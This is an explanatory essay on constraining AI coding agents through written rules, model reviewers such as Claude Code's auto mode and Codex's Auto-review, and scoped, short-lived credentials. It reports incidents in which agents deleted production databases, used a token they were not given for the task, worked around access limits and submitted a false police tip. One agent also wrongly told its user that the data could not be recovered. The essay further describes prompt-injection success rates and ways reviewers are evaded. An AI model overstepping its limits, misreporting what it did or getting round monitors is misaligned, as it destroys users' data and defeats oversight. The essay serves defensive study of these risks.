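The occasions are probably not independent, though. The same model reads the same sentence every time, and whatever made it fail once, such as an ambiguous phrase or a task that conflicts with the rule, is often still there the next time. OpenCode's use of the found token looked closer to all-or-nothing than to random variation between occasions. In the extreme case, a rule would always work in 80% of settings and never in the other 20%, so the chance of ten clean occasions would be 80%. The true figure is probably between 11% and 80%, and nobody has the data to narrow that range.

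The expected number of breaches in ten occasions is two whether or not breaches are correlated. If they are correlated, they cluster, so most users of a rule may see no breaches and come to trust it, while a few see many. This clustering is a risk if someone is looking for the settings where the rule fails. It also makes a short trial a poor guide, because ten clean runs of the same task may provide little more evidence than one.

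### Limits that failed on real systems

Replit is a service where people build software by describing what they want to an agent. Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, had worked with the agent for nine days on an app for business contacts when he told it to freeze the code. Nolan (2025), in *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database*, reported that the agent deleted the live database during the freeze, in July 2025. According to SFist (2025), it had also disregarded an instruction to show all proposed changes before making them. Either written instruction would have prevented the deletion if the agent had followed it.

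Most public information about the case comes from Lemkin's own posts and screenshots, although Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* reports that Replit's chief executive apologised. In the screenshots, the agent wrote that it "panicked", but it produced that text afterwards, when questioned, so it is weak evidence of what caused the deletion. The agent also wrongly told Lemkin that recovery was impossible. *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, an account on a University of Alicante blog, reports that Replit was able to recover his data, and The Stack points out that Replit's documentation already described a rollback feature that covers database changes. The ability to restore the data limited the damage and did not depend on the agent's understanding.

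Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes more varied failures. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, accessed data for which a site required a token or a fee, and got around limits in its own web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic judges the real-world impact to be minimal.

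*Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (Anderson, 2026) describes two cases involving forms. In the first, the model Claude Haiku 4.5 had the task of inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On 18 July, it sent a false tip about an unsolved killing to a Philadelphia police site. In the other, a model submitted forms on a government website instead of stopping before submission.

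*Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), a summary on the Korean PyTorch forum, describes cases from a report by Anthropic. In most of them, the agent could not finish its task as given and worked around a restriction instead of stopping, which Anthropic calls persistence. The restrictions were technical rather than written (a token, a fee and a tool's built-in limits), and the agent got past them because they had gaps. But an agent that works around a server's refusal may also work around a written limit, which is easier to get past. Since the report is a collection of examples, it cannot show how often this happens.

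According to the same summary, Anthropic thinks it might have avoided some of the failures if its evaluation tasks had clearly stated the target, the permitted actions and the network boundary. It adds that it relies on several layers of defence because ambiguous tasks also come up every day in real use.

*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company immediately enforced a limit by cutting live web access for its internal evaluations. The access is to stay off until the company has confirmed its security and monitoring measures. An agent with no route to the internet cannot send a tip to the police, however it interprets its task. But these evaluations no longer test how the agent behaves on the live web, where it went wrong.

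### Why write rules at all?

Written limits are worth having even at 80% compliance, because they are cheap and quick to change. In Dhuri's study, the rules file added about 3 cents to Claude Code tasks that cost 78 cents on average. Anyone who can edit a text file can change a rule without waiting for an engineer to alter a server.

The reduction in risk can also be large. In the earlier illustration of the cleanup agent, a sentence about other people's workloads that prevented 80% of the bad runs would cut the expected loss from 0.5 workloads per run to 0.1. This assumes that Malhotra's figure holds for a prohibition, which is optimistic. The worst case would be as bad as before.

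Written rules can also cover things that a server cannot check, such as whether an agent is using credentials it was not given for the task. A server can verify what a valid token permits, but it usually has no record of which task the token was meant for. Written rules can also include exceptions that require interpretation. The operator of the cluster-tidying agent might want it to leave colleagues' workloads alone unless the owner has asked for their removal. A model can interpret an informal request in a chat message, but an ordinary permission system cannot. Infrastructure could enforce some written rules, but it can block only what someone has listed in advance.

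Knowing the reason for a limit helps an agent handle cases that the written rules don't cover. An agent that knows a deletion is dangerous because some training jobs have no saved copy may also hesitate to restart a job, even if no rule mentions restarting. A proxy that blocks the deletion with an error doesn't give the agent that reason.

Written rules are easy to add, so teams keep adding them. Malhotra warns that this text accumulates and needs pruning. Each new rule may conflict with another, as happened with Codex CLI, or become outdated while agents continue to follow it.

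## Can a second model do the reviewing?

A model reviewer doesn't get tired, and it has no task of its own to finish. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) explains that OpenAI separates the reviewer from the agent because training an agent to complete tasks creates pressure to treat an approval step as another obstacle, while a reviewer only has to decide whether an action should run.

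The best documented reviewer is part of auto mode, a Claude Code setting that Anthropic described in detail on 25 March 2026. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, recent versions start interactive terminal sessions in auto mode by default.

### One deletion, step by step

Suppose the cluster-tidying agent runs in auto mode and its operator has asked it to clean up old workloads. Its tool calls go through a sequence that Anthropic set out in March and has since adjusted:

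1. Claude Code applies the user's deny and allow rules. Auto mode ignores allow rules broad enough to permit any code at all, since the most dangerous commands would otherwise skip review.
2. Read-only actions and edits to files inside the project run without review, because users can inspect and undo those edits through version control. A few protected files, including the agent's own settings, are exceptions.
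3. Everything else goes to the reviewer, including shell commands and web requests. A fast filter gives a one-word answer, with instructions to block if in doubt.
4. If the fast filter objects, the same model reads the same material again and reasons about it before deciding. This slower check releases harmless actions that the filter stopped.
5. An approved action runs, and a separate probe scans the output for signs of prompt injection. If it finds any, it adds a warning before the agent reads the output. If the reviewer blocks the action, the agent receives a refusal and an instruction to find a safer approach without working around the block.

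A command to delete a workload reaches the reviewer at the third step. The reviewer applies rules written in ordinary prose, which Anthropic arranges in tiers. Hard denials, such as the one against sending secrets to an outside address, apply even if the user asked for the action. A listed exception overrides a soft denial, as does a user message that specifically describes the action. For example, a user can authorise overwriting a branch's shared history by asking for exactly that, but not by asking to "clean up the repo".

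By default, the reviewer should block changes to a shared cluster that go beyond the resource the user named, but it should let an agent delete the exact jobs it created earlier in the session. "Clean up old workloads" doesn't name a specific job, so the reviewer should stop an agent with that instruction from deleting a colleague's job. Anthropic reports a similar case among its own staff. In a long session, Claude tried to kill processes across roughly two thousand pods (the units in which a cluster runs programs) and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of processors. The reviewer flagged the commands before they ran.

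After three blocks in a row or 20 in total, auto mode pauses and permission prompts return. Any allowed action resets the count of consecutive blocks, and auto mode resumes if the user approves the prompted action. The original design ended the run if nobody was there to answer. According to Anthropic's later documentation, the blocked action still doesn't run but the agent keeps working, so it can keep proposing alternatives.

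### What the reviewer does not see

The reviewer reads the user's messages, the project's rules file and the agent's tool calls, except for simple lookups. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations so that the agent can't talk the reviewer into a bad decision, for instance by claiming that a workload is its own. It also withholds tool outputs because that is where an attacker would plant instructions.

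On Anthropic's test set of overeager actions, a reviewer that saw only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls did better than one that also saw the agent's messages and the tool outputs. A reviewer that saw only the tool calls missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

The drawback is that a reviewer that doesn't see tool output often can't check facts. If a user asks the agent to cancel "my job" and the agent looks up its number, the reviewer sees a command with a number in it and can't tell where the number came from. On the cluster, the labels that identify a workload's owner would normally appear only in tool output.

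Anthropic has filled some of these gaps with facts from the harness. Claude Code checks for unsaved work before a command that could discard it, and gives the reviewer the result. The reviewer also has instructions to block a sweeping forced deletion if the target depends on output the reviewer never saw. An operator can write a program that attaches notes to a tool's result for the reviewer to read. The tidying agent's operator could use one to supply ownership labels.

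If a user tells the agent not to delete anything until they have looked, the reviewer treats that as a reason to block deletions. But the reviewer gets this limit from rereading the conversation each time, so it can lose the limit, as the agent can, when the harness summarises earlier messages. Anthropic tells users who need a hard guarantee to write a deny rule.

### A reviewer at the edge of a sandbox

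OpenAI's Codex has a narrower reviewer, called Auto-review, which considers only requests to do something Codex's sandbox doesn't allow. In an illustrative snapshot of OpenAI's internal use, Trębacz and colleagues count 10,000 actions, of which 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. Auto-review approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after three.

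The two companies also disagree about what a reviewer should read. The comparison below draws on OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the product's documentation, and on Anthropic's.

| | Auto mode (Claude Code) | Auto-review (Codex) |
|---|---|---|
| What it reviews | Most actions other than reads and edits inside the project | Requests to cross the sandbox boundary |
| Agent's messages to the user | Hidden | Shown |
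| Tool outputs | Hidden | Relevant ones shown |
| When it gives up | After 3 blocks in a row or 20 in total | After 3 denials in a row or 10 in the last 50 reviews |
| What happens then | Permission prompts return | The agent's turn ends |

Auto-review can also run read-only checks to find missing context, although it rarely does. It could therefore look up who owns a workload, but an attacker's text in a tool output could also reach it. Nobody has published a test that varies only whether the reviewer sees tool outputs. Anthropic's comparison favours hiding them, but it covered only overeager actions and one reviewer.

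A user can approve an action that Auto-review denied, but the approval covers only one retry of that exact action. The retry goes through review again, so the reviewer can still refuse it.

On synthetic tests, Auto-review denied 90.3% of overeager actions and 99.3% of prompt injection attacks that tried to run foreign code, expose secrets or upload data. The injection figure falls to 90.2% when destructive deletions and data tampering are included. Trębacz and colleagues say that Auto-review allowed most of the missed cases because it rated them not serious enough to deny, and that researchers often agreed. OpenAI built and ran these tests itself, on different cases from Anthropic's, so comparing the two companies' percentages does not show which reviewer is better.

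Codex and Claude Code differ more clearly when an action isn't reviewed. In Codex, the sandbox still limits actions that Auto-review does not check. Claude Code users can add a sandbox, but auto mode does not require one. Trębacz and colleagues warn that a model hiding its intentions could act inside the sandbox, where the reviewer would not check it, or make a harmful request look benign.

### Mistaking partial consent for consent

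Anthropic tested the March version of auto mode on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees, on 52 real overeager actions from their sessions, and on 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data. It reported results for the fast filter alone and for the filter followed by the reasoning check.

| | Harmless calls blocked | Overeager actions missed | Synthetic leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
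| With the reasoning check | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The reasoning check makes auto mode usable but less safe. It cuts needless blocks from 850 to 40 per 10,000 harmless calls. If one call in a thousand is dangerous, about ten dangerous calls would accompany those 10,000. The filter alone would miss 0.7 of them on average, and the full system would miss 1.7. Avoiding about 810 interruptions seems worth letting through one more dangerous action, unless that action is very destructive.

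Even then, only about one in six blocks would be justified. At the same assumed rate, the full system would correctly block about eight actions and wrongly block 40. These false positives do little harm, because the agent usually finds another way to continue.

Anthropic calls the 17% miss rate "the honest number" because it comes from real attempts by an agent trying to help. But it represents about nine of 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 9% to 30%. The sample also includes only actions that an employee refused or somebody flagged afterwards. If people tend to overlook the same actions as the reviewing model, the true rate is higher.

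In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer correctly identified that a command would delete something or overwrite shared history, but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. It found evidence of consent without checking that the consent covered everything the action would affect. For example, a user who said "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) had not asked the agent to overwrite the branch's history. In other cases, the reviewer treated the user's approval of a similar earlier action as approval of the new one.

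This is hard to fix because users rarely spell out everything they want. A reviewer that required explicit permission for every detail would block a lot of work that users obviously meant to authorise. Anthropic tried changing the reviewer's instructions but found no remedy whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. The hard denials avoid the problem for leaks because they apply even if the user consented, but a similar ban on deletions would make a cleanup agent useless.

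*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) independently tested auto mode on this kind of ambiguity, using 128 requests for routine system maintenance. In each, the user's aim was clear but the targets, the possible damage or the level of risk was not. Claude Code responded with 253 actions that changed something, and auto mode let through 81.0% of the dangerous ones.

Part of the reason is that 93 of the 253 actions were edits inside the project, which the reviewer never received. Agents sometimes edited a file to get the same effect as a shell command, particularly in cleanup tasks, where auto mode missed 92.9% of the dangerous actions. Anthropic allows such edits because version control can undo them, but that is less reassuring if another program acts on the file before the edit is undone.

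The result is nearly as bad for the 160 actions that the reviewer did see. The reviewer missed 70.3% of the dangerous ones. It blocked the other 29.7%, but it also blocked 31.9% of the harmless ones, so on these tasks a block gave essentially no information about whether the action was dangerous.

Ji and colleagues deliberately chose ambiguous cases and do not think their result contradicts Anthropic's figure for ordinary traffic. They also tested the version available in April, and Anthropic has since changed the model behind the reviewer and added many rules. But vague instructions to clean things up are common, and the tidying agent's operator gave one. The operator would do better to name the workloads the agent may delete, or at least to say how to identify them.

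### What a person adds to the reviewer

In Anthropic's experiment with paid testers, the reviewer blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89%), and its rate did not fall as sessions got longer. Anthropic also reports that the reviewer blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and that testers refused six that it allowed. The remaining combinations follow from these numbers:

| | Reviewer blocked | Reviewer allowed | Total |
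|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If a command had to get past both, they would have stopped 943, or 89.6%. Also asking a person about every command would therefore have raised the catch rate by only 0.6 percentage points.

The testers refused 5% of the commands that the reviewer missed, compared with 15% of those it caught. The gap is unlikely to be chance, and suggests that the commands the reviewer missed were also harder for people to recognise. Multiplying the two miss rates would therefore be wrong, because it assumes that their mistakes are independent. A fresh and careful person would probably catch more of the remaining 116, but this experiment gives little basis for estimating how many.

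Anthropic, which commissioned the experiment, does not report how many different commands the experiment used. If there were only a few, the 89% depends heavily on how the reviewer treats each one. The planted commands were also unrelated to anything the tester had asked for, so they lacked the partial consent that caused most of the misses in March. For overeager actions, 89% is therefore probably too high, and 83% is the better guide despite the small sample.

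Anthropic also compared harm in real sessions that used manual approval with harm in those that used auto mode. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts that allowed this use of their data. A model then graded how serious any harm was and whether the user had explicitly asked for it. Unrequested harm at least as serious as deleting rows from a live database appeared in 6.3% of the manual-approval sessions and 2.4% of the auto-mode sessions.

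This evidence is weaker than the experiment because users chose their own mode. Anthropic advises people to review changes to live systems themselves, and if they follow that advice, manual sessions will contain more work that could damage those systems. The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, so they depend on what got a session flagged in each mode. They are consistent with auto mode preventing harm, but the benefit could be quite different from the apparent factor of 2.6.

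### Attackers who adapt

Unlike an overeager agent, an attacker is trying to get past the reviewer. Anthropic worked with Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, which inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Apollo shared some of the successful attacks, Anthropic strengthened the reviewer, and Apollo retested it. Across all the attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

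Anthropic had seen some of these attacks while making the changes, so the results on a set that Apollo withheld are more informative. On that set, the improved reviewer caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. If the miss rate there also started at 12%, it would have fallen to nearly 8%, which would mean that most of the improvement carried over to unfamiliar attacks. Anthropic does not say whether the stricter reviewer also blocked more harmless actions.

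Trajectory Labs, a testing company that Anthropic commissioned to measure prompt injection, ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review.

But this is weak evidence about auto mode's reviewer, because the Claude models resisted nearly every attack on their own and left it almost nothing to stop. With every permission check turned off, attacks on them succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average. The effect of review is easier to see in Codex, where attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access. Auto-review prevented about two-thirds of those successes, though OpenAI has since released a new version.

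Trajectory Labs had also optimised its attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and did not adapt them to the models it tested. Even if all 720 attempts were independent, the true success rate could be as high as about 0.4% despite zero observed successes. But the attempts were repeats of 72 scenarios, and zero successes in 72 would allow a rate of up to about 4% for new scenarios of the same kind.

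An attack aimed at the current system succeeded far more often. The security researcher Johann Rehberger tested Claude Opus 5 in auto mode with three versions of an attack whose steps each looked harmless, according to The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code*. He ran each version five times, and the attack succeeded 60% to 80% of the time. The sample is tiny, but it shows that the zero success rate does not extend to every motivated attacker. By Rehberger's account, Anthropic replied that auto mode is working as designed and is a convenience feature, "not a security guarantee".

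Other prompt injection figures vary just as much with the test. The Decoder reports that, in a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, 2.6% against Mythos 5, 2.8% against Fable 5 and 5.5% against the earlier Opus 4.8. Opus 5 also resisted every attack in 129 browser scenarios, but only in products with auto mode turned on.

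The success of an injection attack can depend more on the number of attempts and the agent's environment than on the model. VentureBeat reports that in February 2026 tests of Opus 4.6, none of 200 attempts succeeded in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a graphical interface, attackers had succeeded 57.1% of the time by the 200th attempt, even with safeguards. These rates have fallen quickly in newer models, but no single percentage describes a model's resistance to injection.

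Willison thinks no version of auto mode could handle a case where a project's setup instructions lead the agent to run a malicious package from an outside source. Installing and running packages is ordinary work, and the command itself may look harmless. A reviewer that judges actions by what the user wanted has the same difficulty when an attacker tricks the user into making the request, as in the phishing exercise at Anthropic.

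### Fewer accidents, the same worst case

At a miss rate of 17%, the chance that at least one of five dangerous actions gets through, if the reviewer's mistakes are independent, is

1 − 0.83⁵ ≈ 0.61

or about 61%. The same calculation gives 44% at the 11% miss rate from the experiment with testers. A reviewer can thus stop most dangerous actions and still be likely to let one through over a few months of heavy use.

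The damage from one miss depends on how much a single command can delete. Suppose the tidying agent tries to delete 500 workloads with 500 separate commands. If the reviewer had an independent 83% chance of blocking each one, it would soon block three in a row and return control to a person, after letting through less than one deletion on average. If the agent instead used a single command to delete all 500, that command would have a 17% chance of getting through. But in practice, a reviewer that wrongly treats one deletion as having the user's consent will probably allow the next for the same reason, so even the separate commands could all get through.

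Anthropic accepts that any defence of this kind will sometimes fail, and describes auto mode as one layer "inside a sandbox, not a substitute for one". In the earlier cleanup agent example, a reviewer with a 17% miss rate reduces the expected loss from 0.5 workloads per run to 0.085, but the worst case is still a loss of 500 workloads.

This is a good argument against relying on a reviewer alone, but it doesn't support going back to prompts, because a person's approval doesn't reduce the blast radius either. The testers also missed nearly eight times as many dangerous commands as the reviewer did. The reviewer is clearly better for people who would otherwise approve prompts by reflex, and the gain is even larger for those who turn checks off altogether. In Anthropic's data from June 2026, a quarter of interactive sessions started with checks off.

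Some of this gain could disappear if people respond by giving agents more to do. Longer unattended runs are one of auto mode's selling points, and business users who adopted it completed about 25% more code changes. A proportional rise in dangerous actions would barely affect the comparison, since an agent would have to attempt about eight times as many before a typical user was worse off than with prompts. Someone who reviews prompts carefully misses far fewer dangerous actions, so their margin is smaller and may not exist. Giving the agent wider access because a second model is reviewing its actions would be a bigger mistake, as it would increase the damage from each miss.

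Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to live infrastructure. This seems to conflict with its finding that people catch so little, but the two can be compatible if the person sees only a few important requests. For example, an operator can add an "ask" rule that forces a prompt for deletions on the cluster and leave the rest to the reviewing model. The operator would then have fewer prompts to answer and more time to check each one.

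The rule that triggers the prompt can also miss operations it is meant to catch. Anthropic notes that such rules recognise commands by how they begin, so the same operation written in another form goes to the reviewer instead of triggering a prompt.

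## What do scoped and short-lived credentials guarantee?

The service that would carry out an operation checks the scoped credential, so the check, unlike an "ask" rule, does not depend on how the agent writes the command. However the cluster-tidying agent words a deletion, the cluster's server receives a request to delete a particular workload and can refuse it.

### How a service checks a request

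A service has to know who is making a request and what they may do. Programs usually prove both with a token, a string of characters they send with each request. Many services issue tokens under OAuth, a standard that lets an app use someone's account without learning their password. *MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of connecting an app to a Google account. The app sends the user to Google's login page, the user agrees, and Google gives the app a temporary token with one or more scopes. Each scope permits a particular set of operations. An app whose only scope is reading calendar events can't create them.

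When a request arrives, the service checks that the token is genuine, unexpired and not revoked, and that its scope covers the operation. It refuses the request if any check fails.

Expiry and revocation both end access, but only expiry works without anyone's attention. The issuer sets a token's expiry time in advance, whereas someone has to notice a problem before revoking a token. Removing an agent's read access also does not recall information it has already passed on, as Wei and Xiong (2026) point out in *Access Control for Agentic AI*.

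Anyone who has a plain token can use it. Services can tie the token to a secret key and require the sender to prove with each request that it has the key, so a stolen token is useless without it. In one standard for this, called DPoP, the proof covers the type of request and the address it goes to, but not the contents, so it does not show that the contents are what somebody approved.

### From a task to a token

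Silverlock, in *The Agent Access Model*, describes how the network company Cloudflare would give an agent access for one task at a time. It is a proposed design, with no measurements of how well it works. For the tidying agent, it would go roughly like this:

1. The operator approves a template for cleanup tasks. It permits listing workloads and deleting those in the operator's own namespace, for ten minutes.
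2. When a cleanup task starts, a trusted service compares the template with the operator's own rights and issues a token for whatever both allow. The agent can ask for less than this but not for more.
3. The agent writes a tool call. A proxy intercepts it, checks it against the task's limits and attaches the token. The model never sees the key that makes the token usable, so no planted text can persuade the model to reveal it.
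4. The cluster's server checks the token and either deletes the workload or refuses.
5. The token expires no later than the task ends. If the agent turns out to need wider access, somebody has to authorise a new task.

MiniScope, built by Zhu and colleagues, also keeps the user's real credentials in a proxy. The agent gets only a session token, which the proxy exchanges for those credentials after checking the call. The credentials may permit more than the session does, and then only the proxy's check enforces the narrower limit. In Silverlock's design, the token itself has narrow permissions, so the server would still refuse an out-of-scope request that a faulty proxy let through.

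### The guarantee and its conditions

A scoped credential guarantees that an operation outside its scope fails, whatever the agent intends or has read. Noyan points out in *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* that an agent can't misuse a credential it doesn't have, however it reasons. In the earlier illustration, a bad cleanup run tried to delete 500 workloads belonging to other people. A credential limited to the operator's namespace would reduce the expected loss and the worst-case loss to zero, which neither a human nor a model reviewer could do.

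This guarantee holds only if the check is correct, the agent can't reach a stronger credential, and the scopes are fine enough to separate the access the task needs from the access it doesn't.

Services often fail to check credentials correctly. Wei and Xiong cite a 2026 study of 7,973 live servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. About 41% of the servers exposed tools without any authentication. The study also tested 119 servers that used OAuth and found at least one authentication flaw in each. Agent frameworks may not make up for this. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) reports that the frameworks it audited control which tools an agent has but, by default, do not authorise each call.

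Coarse scopes are also common. In Wei and Xiong's example, permission to send mail does not restrict which mail the agent sends. The operator may have decided that the agent should send only one summary to Alice, but the mail service checks only that the credential is valid. The operator's restriction is lost even though every component works correctly.

### A token in an unrelated file

The software company PocketOS lost its production database on 24 April 2026 because an AI agent found a credential that had nothing to do with its task. According to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, the agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Claude Opus 4.6. *Company Database Deleted by AI Agent* (Alger, 2026) relays the account of PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane. The agent was doing routine work in a staging environment, where the company tests changes, when it ran into a credential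 mismatch. It decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider. It looked for a token, found one in an unrelated file and deleted the production database in nine seconds.

Abdelwahab writes in Railway's own report, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, that the token was long-lived and gave access to everything in the account, the broadest kind of token Railway offers. The agent sent its request straight to Railway's API, which deleted the volume immediately. Someone deleting it through Railway's website would have had 48 hours to undo the deletion. Railway later recovered the data and added the same 48-hour delay to its API.

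Abdelwahab says that a suitable narrower token existed, but that Railway's interface did not make the right choice obvious. This is only partly convincing. According to The Daily WTF's *empty pockets*, Crane's team had wanted a script to change domain settings in production, and even Railway's narrowest token of this kind can do anything within one environment. A narrower token would have protected the company's other projects, but a production token could still have deleted the production database. Preventing the deletion would have required a token scope that allowed only changes to domain settings.

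A short expiry time could also have prevented the incident. If the token had expired when the script finished, it would no longer have worked when the agent found it. Railway now offers agents a connection that uses short-lived tokens, keeps none of them on disk, and lets the user choose which projects the agent can reach.

### Whose identity should the agent use?

Operators can let an agent act as its user, give it its own standing account, or create an identity for each agent or session.

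| Arrangement | What the agent can do | Whom the service's log names | When access ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's own permissions | Whatever the user can do | The user | When the user's login or token ends |
| A standing service account | Whatever any of its tasks might need | The account | Often only when someone changes the key |
| An identity for each agent or session | What the operator granted it | The agent, and ideally the user and task | With the session, if the operator sets it up that way |

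Letting the agent act as the user is the easiest option to set up, and the agent can never do more than the user could. But few tasks need all of a user's permissions, and you can't tell from the log whether the agent or the user deleted something.

A service account at least separates the agent's actions from the person's. Silverlock thinks these accounts suit agents badly because they were designed for long-lived programs such as payroll systems, and companies often give them broad scopes and rarely change their keys. An agent may need access for only a few minutes. If many people share the agent, someone with few permissions can also ask it to use the account's broader permissions, which recreates the confused deputy problem.

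If each session has its own identity, the token can record which agent is acting, for whom, and on what task. This makes incidents easier to investigate and lets an operator cut off one agent without affecting the rest. But an identity doesn't by itself limit what an agent can do, and a session identity with administrator rights is as dangerous as an administrator's password for as long as it lasts. Microsoft's *least privilege for ai agents identity access and tool binding* (2026) therefore recommends combining a managed identity with permissions limited by role.

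None of the three arrangements works well for an agent that serves a whole team. In Silverlock's example, Alice is allowed to see revenue data and Bob is not. If the agent summarises a discussion using Alice's data and Bob then asks about it, a full answer leaks the data. Restricting the agent to what both are allowed to see would prevent the leak but make the agent less useful to Alice. Silverlock knows of no widely deployed system that solves this.

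### Limits by role and limits by task

A person or program has to choose a credential's scope before a service can enforce it. Companies usually assign permissions by job role, since changing an employee's access for every task would take too much work. Agents receive their tasks as text, so software could read each task and choose the permissions for it.

Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, tested this on 600 tasks from six departments of an invented company. Each task had a label listing the fewest permissions it needed, out of 15 such as reading a database or sending external email. Noyan trained a small language model on 500 of the tasks and tested it on the other 100. An agent received a permission only if it passed three layers:

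- a role limit, which fixes the most that anyone in a department can have;
- a task classifier, the trained model, which reads the task description and predicts what the task needs;
- a set of prohibitions, which remove one of two permissions that are dangerous together, such as reading the database and making web requests, unless company policy allows that department to combine them.

Noyan scored the layers by how much risky access they removed. A high-risk permission counts for three points, a medium-risk one for two and a low-risk one for one. The list has four, eight and three of these, so an agent with every permission has an exposure of

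4 × 3 + 8 × 2 + 3 × 1 = 31 points

Suppose a task needs one high-risk and one medium-risk permission, together worth five points. A system that grants exactly those removes 26 of the 31 points, or 84%. If it also grants an unnecessary medium-risk permission, it removes 24 points, or 77%. If it instead grants only the medium-risk permission the task needs, it removes 29 points and scores 94%, even though the agent can't do the task. The score therefore means little unless it is reported with the share of tasks that were denied a permission they needed.

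| Layers in use | Exposure removed | Tasks that lost a needed permission |
|---|---|---|
| Role limits | 27.9% | 2% |
| Task classifier | 84.2% | 21% |
| Role limits and classifier | 84.4% | 23% |
| All three layers | 84.4% | 23% |

Limiting permissions by task removed far more exposure than limiting them by role. Giving every agent all 15 permissions is an unrealistically bad starting point, but the classifier also removed 78.3% of the exposure that remained after the role limits. Adding the role limits to the classifier raised the score by only 0.2 percentage points, and that gain came from two tasks where the role limits mistakenly took away a permission the task needed.

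About 4.85 points of exposure remained per task on average. By Noyan's separate measure of unnecessary permissions, only about 0.53 of those points came from access the task did not need. Even a perfect classifier could not have removed the other 89% or so, because the task required that access.

Withholding a needed permission in more than a fifth of tasks is a serious drawback, because the agent then has to ask for more access or fail. Before the experiments, Noyan decided that a version fit for real use must withhold a needed permission in fewer than 10% of tasks, and that at least 90% of the permissions it granted must be correct, averaged across the 15 types. No version met both requirements. Claude Haiku 4.5, a larger general-purpose model, came closer to the first. At matching settings, it withheld a needed permission in 11% of tasks, compared with 21% for the small model, but it also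 granted an unnecessary one in 42%, compared with 23%.

The prohibitions had no effect because the classifier never granted a forbidden pair. Noyan also tested them without the classifier, as if an attacker had got past it. In that test, the prohibitions removed 11.5% to 13.6% of the exposure left by the role limits in three departments and none in the other three. In the three departments where they helped, they also blocked 6% to 31% of legitimate tasks. Most of the blocked tasks needed only one permission from a forbidden pair, but the role included both. Noyan suggests applying the prohibitions when an agent tries to use the second permission. In principle, this would have avoided 56 of the 57 blocks, but Noyan did not test it.

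These results come from an invented company, and a language model wrote the labels, although an independent expert agreed with nearly all of them. With only 100 test tasks, the true share of tasks that would lose a needed permission could plausibly be from 16% to 32%. The training and test tasks came from the same six departments, so the classifier might do worse on tasks from a new department.

A bigger gap in the evaluation is that every task was legitimate. The classifier is a model that reads the task description, and Noyan acknowledges that it will grant too much if an attacker has tampered with that description. The service would then enforce a scope the attacker had chosen. The best reason to keep the role limits, even though they add very little to the score, is that they cap what the classifier can grant in such a case.

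### Deriving permissions from a plan

MiniScope doesn't rely on a model to choose the scope. The agent submits a plan listing the tool calls it intends to make, and an ordinary program works out the smallest permissions that cover them. Let x be 1 for each scope the program grants and 0 for each it doesn't. It then solves

minimise Σ cost(v) · x(v), with at least one granted scope covering every planned call

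where v runs over the available scopes and the cost of a scope is the number of operations it permits. Suppose a plan has two calls. One scope covers both but permits 30 operations, while two narrower scopes cover one call each and permit four and six. The program grants the two narrower scopes, at a cost of 10. Real services have many such overlaps. In Google Calendar, an app can get permission for 24 of the 37 operations in more than one way.

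Models choose broader scopes than MiniScope does. On tasks that involved several applications, GPT 5's scopes permitted 12% more operations than MiniScope's, and those of the open model Qwen 3 permitted more than twice as many. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a related test with 544 scenarios, in which 6 of 11 agents picked an unnecessarily powerful tool more than 30% of the time.

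Companies also ask for more permissions than they need. In 2025, Zhu and colleagues found that ChatGPT's connection to Gmail requested permission for 50 operations, but its advertised functions needed only 32. The extra operations included changing and deleting emails, although the interface only offered reading them. MiniScope slowed agents down by 1–6%, not counting the time users spent on approvals.

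By default, though, MiniScope measures a scope's size by the number of operations it permits, so deleting an email counts the same as listing one. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) notes that Zhu and colleagues do not discuss whether the best solution is unique. Two sets of permissions could be equally small by this measure but expose quite different things.

The permissions are also only the minimum for the agent's plan, which may not be the best plan for the task. Wei and Xiong give the example of an agent that could write a report from local records or by sending those records to an outside analysis service. Permissions that exactly fit the second plan can still be excessive, because the agent didn't need to send the records anywhere.

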